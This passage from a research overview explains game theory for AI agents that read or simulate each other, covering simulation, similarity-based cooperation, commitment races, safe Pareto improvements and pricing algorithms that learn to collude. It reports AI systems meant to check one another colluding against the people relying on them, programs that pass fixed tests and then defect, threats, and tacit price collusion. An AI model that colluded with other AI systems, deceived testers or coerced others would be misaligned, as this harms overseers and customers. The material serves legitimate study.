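This is easy when Bob's program doesn't simulate other programs. In the pirates' game, all three need to watch one another, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about the others only by running them can sustain 10 each without shared random numbers. But they recover a folk theorem for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The game with transfers is one of these, and cooperation there is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6. It is not known which payoffs simulation can sustain in other games.

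### Paying to simulate

Running another agent can be expensive, and sometimes only one side can do it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay a cost *c* to learn what the other's program will do. In the main example from this line of work, Bob's robot offers Alice an investment. If she invests, both get 20 when the robot cooperates, but she loses 100 and Bob gains 100 when it defects. Suppose both get 0 if she refuses. Without simulation, the robot would defect, so Alice refuses.

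Suppose simulation costs 5. If the robot defects with probability *d*, investing blindly earns Alice 20 − 120*d*, while simulating first and investing only if the robot will cooperate earns her 20(1 − *d*) − 5. The two are equal when *d* is 5 percent. If Alice invests blindly one time in five and simulates otherwise, defecting earns Bob 100 × 1/5 = 20, the same as cooperating. These probabilities form an equilibrium in which Alice averages 14 and Bob 20. The robot has to defect occasionally because otherwise Alice would have no reason to simulate, and if she never simulated, the robot would always defect.

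The rate of defection falls toward zero as the cost does. If the cost is above about 16.7, Alice no longer gains by simulating, and the game is effectively the original one. At any positive cost, there is also still an equilibrium in which Alice refuses to invest and the robot defects, so a low cost makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

If someone pays Alice to simulate, she always does, so Bob's program becomes a commitment that she sees before she acts. This helps both players in this game. In Chicken, Bob could use the commitment to stand firm, leaving Alice to yield. Kovařík and colleagues find that simulation can benefit either player while harming the other, and can even harm both.

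*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers a robot whose probabilities Alice can learn but whose random draws she cannot predict. If she can learn the probabilities for free, Bob does best with a robot that defects slightly less than one time in six, just rarely enough for her to invest. He averages about 33 and she gets almost nothing. Alice does better if she can also make a smaller investment, which pays both players 10 if the robot cooperates and transfers 25 from her to Bob if it defects. She would switch to it if the robot defected more than about 12 percent of the time, so Bob prefers to stay below that rate. He then averages about 29 and she averages about 6.

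### Cooperation based on similarity

Companies may be unwilling to release a program that others can run, and a neural network is usually too large for another network to take as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, studies how much cooperation is possible when each agent sees only one number, a noisy measure of how different the two agents are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might see that they come from the same code base.

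In their simplest example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each designer chooses a threshold for their agent. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold.

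If both designers choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose Alice lowers hers to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. Her agent now defects with probability 2*x*, because its threshold is lower and the gap is larger. Bob's agent observes the same gap and defects with probability *x*. In this game, each defection raises the defector's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3, so Alice's payoff changes by 2*x* − 3*x* = −*x*. Raising her threshold also lowers her payoff, because the wider gap makes Bob's agent sometimes defect while hers still always cooperates. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium.

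The result depends on the payoffs and the noise. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator were 5, as in the usual table, Alice's payoff would be 3 + *x* − 2*x*², and she would gain by lowering her threshold slightly. In the original example, designers can also settle on any common threshold between 0 and 1, with less cooperation at lower thresholds. They can also settle on thresholds of 0 or below, at which both agents always defect.

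Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. For any individually rational outcome that the players can reach by randomizing independently, some measure of difference makes it an equilibrium. The measure in the proof is 0 if both designers submit the intended agents and 1 otherwise, and each agent punishes the other when it receives a 1. This is close to comparing programs with an approved text. The theorem therefore shows that a suitably chosen measure could support these outcomes, but it is weaker evidence about how natural measures will perform.

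More natural measures can rule out unequal outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. They assume that the measure treats the players alike, tends to be lowest for exact copies, and reveals little about agents that are very different. Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both. If the payoffs were unequal, the designer getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's agent. Full transparency does not guarantee equal payoffs, since exact-copy programs can sustain unequal ones.

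### Can agents learn it?

Oesterheld and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They replaced each of the two actions in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a complicated mathematical function. A network cooperated to the extent that its output was close to one function and defected to the extent that it was close to the other. Each network scored −1 under full mutual cooperation and −5 under full mutual defection. Each received as input the average distance between its own outputs and the other network's, plus noise. The two networks took turns training, each to maximize its own score against the other.

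In all 26 runs that started from random networks, at least one player ended with a payoff below −5, and the average payoff was about −5.26. Cooperating only with similar agents benefits an agent only if the other agent already does the same, and a random network almost never does.

The researchers then added a first stage of training, in which each network learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. This taught it to cooperate when the observed difference was low and to move toward defection as the difference rose. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, which is roughly consistent with the theorem about equal payoffs.

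These networks needed help to learn to cooperate. They cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training but partly unlearned this once each was training for its own benefit. The first stage also taught them to tell copies from random networks, which may not prepare them for a capable opponent trained to exploit them. Agents that use simulation can also have trouble learning to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter of agents built like the ε-grounded program. Ordinary training failed to produce cooperation in that study, but methods that account for an agent's influence on its opponent's learning succeeded.

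Two later papers apply similarity to language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), pairs of programs that compared each other's code cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, although DeepSeek-V3 had written both programs in each pair. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) represents similarity as a number from 0 to 1 and calculates how high it must be for cooperation to be the only equilibrium. The threshold is 1/5 when defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 5, and 1/10 when it lowers the other's by 10.

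### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues study a wider range of partial information. Each program receives a probability distribution over a known list of programs it might be facing. If the distribution always identifies the opponent with certainty, the designers are playing the ordinary program game. If it is the same for every opponent, each designer is in effect choosing an action in the base game.

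Information between these extremes may still be useless. Suppose each designer can always replace their program with one that the opponent cannot distinguish from the original but that takes whatever action the designer wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that program equilibria without randomization then have exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria without randomization, so both programs defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their example, Alice tests Bob's program only on a fixed set of inputs, so Bob can submit one that behaves well on those inputs and defects in the real game.

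They also ran experiments with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Mutual cooperation paid 2 each, mutual defection paid 0, and a lone defector got 3 and left the other with −1. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups:

- Both programs always cooperate, and each designer gets 2. In every such equilibrium, both designers choose DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9.
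- Both designers mix three other programs. Mutual cooperation occurs 11 times in 18, and each designer averages 1.5.
- Both programs always defect, and each designer gets 0.

To see which equilibrium a population might reach, the researchers used *replicator dynamics*, a model in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. Every simulated population that started from a random mix of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. DUPOC sometimes survived alone, but more often it shared the population with the unconditional cooperator and a version of Tit for Tat. Howard's tournament had suggested that a conditional cooperator could spread, and in these simulations one did so among more varied opponents.

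The result held up fairly well under other assumptions. With two of three other lists of programs, every population reached full cooperation, and with the third, 97.5 percent did. The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on the unsolved problem about proof length. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to that problem, 95.9 percent of populations still reached full cooperation.

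The researchers then varied how much each program learned about its opponent, drawing the information from similarities in either the programs' behavior or their code. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, and raised it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if it assigns at least 80 percent probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity.

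At each caution level, full cooperation appeared abruptly once transparency reached a threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behavior, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behavior and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

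Duclaux and colleagues do not consider more cooperation necessarily good. They have in mind AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work, where cooperation would mean colluding against the people who rely on them. In that setting, the results are a reason to limit what the agents can learn about one another.

The exact thresholds probably generalize poorly to other settings. With only eight programs and a fixed rule for when to cooperate, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch a program's action against several opponents at once. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer to the proof-length problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

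The fixed list also makes it harder for a designer to write a deceptive program that resembles a cooperative one. On AXRP, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words as a sign of cooperation. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected.

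## Choosing among many equilibria, and the race to commit

Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to divide. Each submits a program that demands a whole number of units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each person gets what their program demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Demands of 5 and 5 are an equilibrium, because a person who asked for more would get nothing and one who asked for less would get less. So are demands of 6 and 4, or 9 and 1. Demands of 10 and 10 are also an equilibrium, because neither person can get anything by changing only their own program. If both hope for the larger share and commit their programs to demanding 6, both get nothing.

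Folk theorems like Tennenholtz's show which outcomes can be equilibria, but not which one a designer should aim for. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may pick an equilibrium slightly better for itself than for the others. The resulting combination of strategies may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

### Readable programs that fail to match

Programs can fail to coordinate even when they can read each other's code perfectly. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two people, Alice and Bob, whose AI assistants schedule a meeting. There are three possible slots, and Alice and Bob meet only if their assistants choose the same one. Otherwise both get 0. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each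 of them.

Each could submit a stubborn program that always chooses its owner's favorite slot. Or each could submit a program that gives way to a stubborn opponent but otherwise chooses its owner's favorite slot. If Alice thinks Bob has probably submitted the program that gives way, she does best to submit the stubborn one, which earns her 3 if she is right. If Bob thinks the same about Alice, he also submits a stubborn program, and both get 0.

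DiGiovanni and colleagues call this a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each designer's program is the best one given that designer's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. The designers make the mistake before their programs read anything, so making the code more readable would not correct it.

### The advantage of committing first

The mismatch disappears if one designer commits first and the other sees the commitment before choosing. In the division game, Alice can bind her program to demand 9, and Bob's best response is then to demand 1. Economists call this *Stackelberg commitment*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analyzed a firm that sets its output before its rival does.

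A leader can even gain by committing to an action that would otherwise be a mistake. In the next game, Alice chooses the row.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is dominant for Alice. If they choose at the same time, Bob expects Up and chooses Left, and each gets 1. If Alice first commits to Down, Bob chooses Right and she gets 2. If she instead commits to a program that randomizes, choosing Down slightly more than half the time, Bob still prefers Right and she averages almost 2.5.

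Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a leader in a two-player game can find the best randomized commitment in polynomial time, although no known method finds a Nash equilibrium that quickly in every case. For each action the follower might take, a linear program finds the probabilities that maximize the leader's payoff while keeping that action a best response. The leader then picks the solution with the highest payoff. The problem becomes NP-hard with three players, or when the leader is unsure of the follower's payoffs.

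Having a leader therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach, but the players still need some way to decide who leads. A leader who can randomize does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor.

### The race to commit

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10 units, and each can either commit immediately to demanding 6 or wait. If both wait, they split the units evenly. If only one waits, that player sees the other's commitment and takes the remaining 4.

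| | Bob waits | Bob demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Alice demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If Bob commits with probability *q*, Alice earns 5 − *q* on average by waiting and 6(1 − *q*) by committing, so committing is better when *q* is below 1/5. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each commits one time in five and earns 4.8 on average. One time in 25, both commit and get nothing.

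A more aggressive demand makes the race far more destructive. If players commit to demanding 9, waiting earns 5 − 4*q* and committing earns 9(1 − *q*), so committing is better whenever *q* is below 4/5. In equilibrium, each player commits with probability 4/5, so 64 percent of the time both commit and get nothing. Each averages 1.8, compared with 5 if both waited.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes this dynamic among agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it has enough reason to worry about its reputation. It therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other side has done, because that knowledge might make it give in. Kokotajlo stresses that coming first depends on what each agent knows when it commits rather than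 on clock time. Both agents would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each has an incentive to commit while it still knows little.

Even agents that want to be fair can end up in conflict this way. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. One uses Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of their maximum possible gain.

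For example, suppose the 10 units are divisible and Alice can use at most 6 of them. Nash's solution gives each player 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each player could get, which is 6 for Alice and 10 for Bob, so she gets 3.75 and he gets 6.25. If Alice's program rejects anything less than 5 and Bob's rejects anything less than 6.25, their minimums add up to 11.25 units and they cannot agree.

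One objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats, so machines may not either. Kokotajlo replies that changing a program's code can commit it permanently and also makes the commitment easier to believe, and that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against. Varian gave a related reason to take machines' threats seriously. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that readable code can make aggressive commitments more attractive because the other side can verify them.

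Kokotajlo argues from hypothetical agents, and he says he is not certain the problem is a big one. The calculations above show that the incentive exists in a simple game, and that the damage depends heavily on how much each side tries to take.

### Waiting and conditional commitments

The simplest remedy is for a designer to wait until the other designer's program is visible. If both wait, they can negotiate with full information. But a designer known to wait and accept whatever is left gives the other a reason to commit first.

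Alice could avoid this by binding her program to demand 5 whatever Bob has done. If Bob knows this when he chooses, he gains nothing by demanding 6. But he may have bound himself to 6 before he learned about her policy, perhaps because he expected her to give in. Her policy is then too late to influence him, and both get nothing.

A conditional commitment has a similar problem. Alice's program could demand 6 but settle for 4 if Bob's program is already bound to demand 6. This prevents a mismatch but rewards Bob for binding himself. If he expects her to use such a program, he will demand 6 unconditionally and leave her with 4.

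Alice can reduce this conflict by accepting unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose her program considers 5 fair and accepts a demand of 6 with probability 0.8. Bob then averages 4.8 if he demands 6, so he does better by demanding 5. If his program demands 6 anyway, Alice averages 3.2, and the players lose only 2 of the 10 units on average. But to deter a demand of 9, she would have to accept it with probability below 5/9, so large disagreements still lead to large losses.

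The players could also agree on a waiting period in which they announce commitments and can still withdraw them after seeing each other's. This gives them time to discover any conflict between their demands. It works only if neither player can make a binding commitment outside the agreed procedure or wait until the last moment to announce one.

The view that very capable AI systems will easily solve the problem has not held up well so far. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the proposed method can keep a slight overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

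### Choosing an agent's preferences

A designer can also commit by choosing an agent's preferences. Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who has different incentives and cannot easily back down. The representative's preferences make a particular action their best choice, so the negotiator does not need to bind them to it.

In the earlier game of Chicken, both players got 6 if both yielded and 0 if both stood firm. If only one yielded, that player got 2 and the other got 7. Suppose Bob gives his agent a bonus of 3 for standing firm. The agent now values standing firm at 10 if Alice's agent yields and 3 if it does not, compared with 6 and 2 for yielding, so standing firm is dominant. If Alice's agent can see this, it yields, and Bob gets 7 while Alice gets 2. Alice can do the same, but if both do, both agents stand firm and both designers get 0.

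Suppose two agents without bonuses play the equilibrium in which both randomize, which gives each designer an expected payoff of about 4.67. The designers then face the following game.

| | Bob adds no bonus | Bob adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice adds no bonus** | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice adds a bonus** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The designers' choice of whether to add a bonus is again a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each adds a bonus with probability 7/13 and gets an average payoff of about 3.23. Both agents stand firm at least 29 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent without bonuses. A designer benefits from being the only one to choose its agent's preferences, but both designers are worse off when both can.

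In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found a similar effect among firms. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, an owner gains by rewarding the manager partly for sales instead of only for profit. The manager then produces more, and the rival responds by producing less. But when both owners do this, total output rises and prices fall, which benefits customers but leaves both firms earning less than if their managers cared only about profit. When firms compete on price with somewhat different products, owners instead discourage sales, which raises prices and both firms' profits.

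Designers can also give agents artificial preferences that make conflict less harmful. For example, Alice could make her agent care as much about a worthless file as about her real database. A blackmailer who finds the file slightly easier to delete will threaten that instead. If the agent treats both threats alike, the blackmailer is at least as likely to be paid, but Alice loses nothing of value if the agent refuses. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term *surrogate goal* in a blog post the next year.

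### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalized this idea. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the agents' instructions so that every designer is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. The designers do not have to agree on an equilibrium or estimate how likely each outcome is.

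In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. Each representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can raise an army or not.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
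| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Having an army is better whatever the other country does, so both representatives raise one. Each then has to decide whether to demand the desert. Either country can get it in equilibrium, but if each representative tries for the equilibrium they prefer, the countries go to war.

The countries can avoid war by giving their representatives new instructions, each conditional on the other country doing the same. Neither representative may raise an army. Both must also act as though each country would lose 3 if both demanded the desert, when in fact each would now get 1. The representatives therefore act on the same four payoffs as they would with armies, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that they make the same demands as they would with armies.

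| Who demands the desert | Payoffs before | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose from the agreement, and both can see this without knowing how likely their representatives were to make a demand. If the representatives would have played the equilibrium where both randomize, each making a demand one time in four, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

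The artificial penalty is essential because, if the representatives knew it was harmless for both to demand, demanding would be dominant and each country would always get 1. A country that had expected to get the desert, for a payoff of 2, would have reason to refuse the agreement. The penalty lets the agreement remove the damage of war without changing either side's bargaining position.

A program can implement the agreement if it follows the new instructions when the other program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits anything else gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can arise in a program equilibrium, provided that the original way of playing gives each player at least the minimax value. The programs must be able to call on a capable agent to play whatever game they specify.

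Sometimes one designer can make the improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots choose which of two projects to work on and share a resource that one robot has an incentive to steal. The other robot prevents theft by controlling access, which slows both down. The owner of the robot that might steal can forbid it to do so, but set its rewards so that it negotiates over the projects as before. The other robot can then stop controlling access. If both robots would have chosen the first project, for example, the payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5.

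### What has to be true about the agents

These results depend on two assumptions about how agents play:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such an action does not change how they play.
- If two games have no strictly dominated actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the agents play them in corresponding ways.

The first assumption is common in game theory, though it can fail if the agents can make further commitments. The second is easier to doubt. People often use the names of actions to coordinate, and an agent trained on human text might treat "send an army" differently from "send a diplomat" even if the payoffs are identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game. This preserves the theory but reduces the number of games that the agents must play the same way.

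A designer may also behave differently when conflict becomes less harmful. If a country knows that the agreement will prevent war, it could appoint a more aggressive representative. The other country then has less reason to accept the agreement. The guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the representatives are the same with and without the agreement.

Some good agreements are also not safe. Suppose two agents normally end up with either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, each half the time, so both designers average 2. A guaranteed 3 each would raise both averages, but whichever designer would have received 4 would be worse off. If no available outcome improves on 4 and 0 for both players, no safe agreement can achieve 3 each. To justify choosing 3 each, the designers have to rely on the probabilities of the two outcomes, which the method was meant to avoid.

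### Renegotiation, payments and outside bettors

DiGiovanni and colleagues consider designers who do have beliefs about the probabilities, and let programs renegotiate after a mismatch. A renegotiation program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
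3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done.

In the scheduling example, two stubborn programs could use this procedure to move to slot 3, so that each owner gets 1 instead of 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that designers have no reason to avoid renegotiation if they are certain that others will not punish it. Under similar conditions, designers also have no reason to refuse improvements up to the point where each player gets the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. This guarantees each owner 1 in the scheduling game. When Alice and Bob divide 10 units, however, the efficient outcomes include giving everything to either player, so the guarantee is 0 and does not help.

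*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who act for themselves rather than through representatives whose rewards they can set. The players agree in advance what each combination of symbols, called tokens, will make them do, and then choose their tokens. The real payoffs must keep the same strategic pattern as the original game, so the players cannot simply make a conflict harmless.

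They can instead turn the loss from conflict into a payment to an outsider, who buys the right to it in advance. Take a version of Chicken in which two players who dare each get −9, two who swerve each get 3, and a player who dares alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. Alice and Bob each write down "dare" or "swerve," but both swerve regardless. They then make payments that give each player the payoff for what they wrote. If both wrote "dare," each must end up with −9, so together they pay the outsider 24. In equilibrium, each writes "dare" one time in six, so both do one time in 36, and the right to the payment is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. Alice and Bob split the money from selling it, which raises their combined average payoff from 5.33 to 6, the most the game allows.

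Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between the players greatly increased how often tokens could produce a safe improvement. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) extends the idea by constructing safe Pareto improvements from commitments that others can verify after the game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends it to deciding which game others will play. Whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, for example, can depend on how they would play Chicken. But some comparisons between games hold no matter how the players would play them.

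### Focal points, bargaining solutions and evolution

Safe Pareto improvements can create their own selection problem. Two countries may both want to replace war over the desert with a peaceful outcome, but one may prefer to get the desert whenever they would have fought, while the other prefers to share it. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a designer can accept any safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. This often leaves both better off than war, but someone still has to choose which improvement to propose.

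Schelling's answer to such problems was the *focal point*, an outcome that stands out to everyone. An even split is the obvious choice when Alice and Bob divide 10 units, and a widely published program could be a focal point for designers who have never met. Focal points require no calculation or enforcement. But they depend on shared expectations, and in an unequal game different outcomes may stand out to different people. They are also hard to reconcile with safe Pareto improvements, which assume that agents ignore the names of actions, because those names can be what makes an outcome stand out.

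A bargaining solution can select an outcome even when no outcome stands out. Nash's solution also selects the same outcome whatever units a player's payoffs are measured in. But designers must agree on which solution to use, and the example with 5 and 6.25 shows what can happen if they don't. They must also agree on what each would get without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that in Chicken, each player has an incentive to claim that they expect the equilibrium they prefer. A designer whose claim is believed can demand more under either solution.

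Evolution requires no explicit agreement, because designers gradually adopt whatever programs earn more. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, this process usually led to cooperation, but it can also preserve wasteful outcomes. In the division game, if everyone demands 5, a newcomer who demands 4 gets less and one who demands 6 gets nothing, so the fair convention survives. But suppose one third of the population demands 6 and the rest demand 4. Both groups average 4, while a newcomer who demands 5 gets 5 two thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of only 3.33. The population therefore keeps this pattern, even though both sides get nothing in one meeting out of nine. The outcome depends on where the population starts, and a convention has no time to develop between designers who meet only once.

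## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The programs described so far mostly follow strategies that their designers wrote. A pricing program may instead learn its strategy by trial and error, so the firm using it does not know how it will respond to a competitor. In many experiments by economists, such programs have learned to keep prices high even though nobody told them to and they could not communicate. When this happens, the firms cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense.

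### Two sellers in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard model of a market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and both set their prices at the same time in every period. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm's sales per 100 potential customers are

100 × exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1].

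The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. If the firms meet only once, the Nash equilibrium is for both to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product. The table shows the profits at these two prices, with the row firm's profit first.

| | Other charges 1.92 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charges 1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
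| **Charges 1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the *profit gain*, (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit in the one-period equilibrium and πᴹ is the profit under monopoly. The gain is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

### How Q-learning works

Each firm's program used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here, the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

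new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and γ again measures patience. Suppose α is 0.15, γ is 0.9, the old estimate was 300, the firm has just earned 34, and the best estimate in the new situation is 320. The new estimate is then 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × (34 + 0.9 × 320), or 303.3.

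The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks a price at random to improve its estimate for that price. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the probability of a random price started at 100 percent, fell to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and was below 2 percent after a million. The program started without information about the demand formula or its rival's strategy.

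### What the programs learned

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and amount of experimentation. They stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The average profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent for every combination. Prices were almost always above the one-period equilibrium but rarely as high as a monopolist's. In the setting they examined most closely, the gain was 85 percent, so each firm earned about 32 instead of 22. The gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

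High prices do not prove collusion, because the programs might have missed a chance to earn more by undercutting. To test this, the researchers waited until prices settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Both programs then went back to their learned strategies. The other program responded by cutting its own price, after which both prices gradually rose, usually reaching their old level within five to seven periods. If both firms had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, the firm that undercut ended up worse off.

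If the forced cut was small, both programs went below it in the next period. This fits a punishment better than a drift back to a resting point. The programs never learned grim trigger, probably because an experimental price cut by either one would have ended cooperation for a very long time.

In the experiments cited by Conitzer and Oesterheld, by contrast, standard learning algorithms learned to defect in repeated games. Whether learning leads to cooperation evidently depends on the algorithm and the game.

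### Punishment or failure to learn

Some researchers think that learning programs keep prices high because they experiment too little. A program may try a low price a few times, get poor results because its rival happens to be experimenting too, and then rarely try it again, so it never learns that undercutting is profitable. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, attribute this explanation to Abada and Lambin, who found that forcing programs to explore more pushed prices toward the competitive level. They also cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji on trading algorithms, in which random noise made aggressive trades look bad, so the algorithms stopped trying them.

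An older experiment supports this view. In 2008 Waltman and Kaymak had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. Such programs cannot punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues suspect they failed to learn the best strategy.

Several tests can help tell the two explanations apart:

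- **Force a price cut.** If the other program does not respond and the cut is profitable, the programs have failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues found the opposite.
- **Remove memory or patience.** If prices stay high, punishment cannot be the reason. In Calvano and colleagues' market, programs without memory made only modest gains. When γ was 0.35, the gain was 16 percent, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the limited choice of prices.
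- **Calculate the best response to the rival's final strategy.** In about half the sessions, both programs were already playing one at the prices they had reached. In the others, they usually fell only slightly short.
- **Increase exploration.** If the programs have failed to learn, prices should fall. But this test is less decisive, because frequent random price cuts would also disrupt a system of punishments.

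In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, profit gains tended to be highest when the programs explored extensively. The tests are good evidence that the programs used punishment in this market, but they do not rule out poor learning in others. Learning was incomplete even in this market, since the programs' strategies were very rarely optimal in situations that did not normally arise.

If prices are high because programs have failed to learn, a firm can gain by switching to a better program, but if punishment keeps prices high, no firm gains by switching and the high prices can last. The learning method may also affect prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research in which prices depended on whether an algorithm learned from *counterfactual payoffs*, the profits it would have made at prices it did not charge.

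Prices can also rise without punishment or mistakes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) model firms that differ in how often they can change prices and choose algorithms that respond to rivals' prices. Simple algorithms of this kind can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

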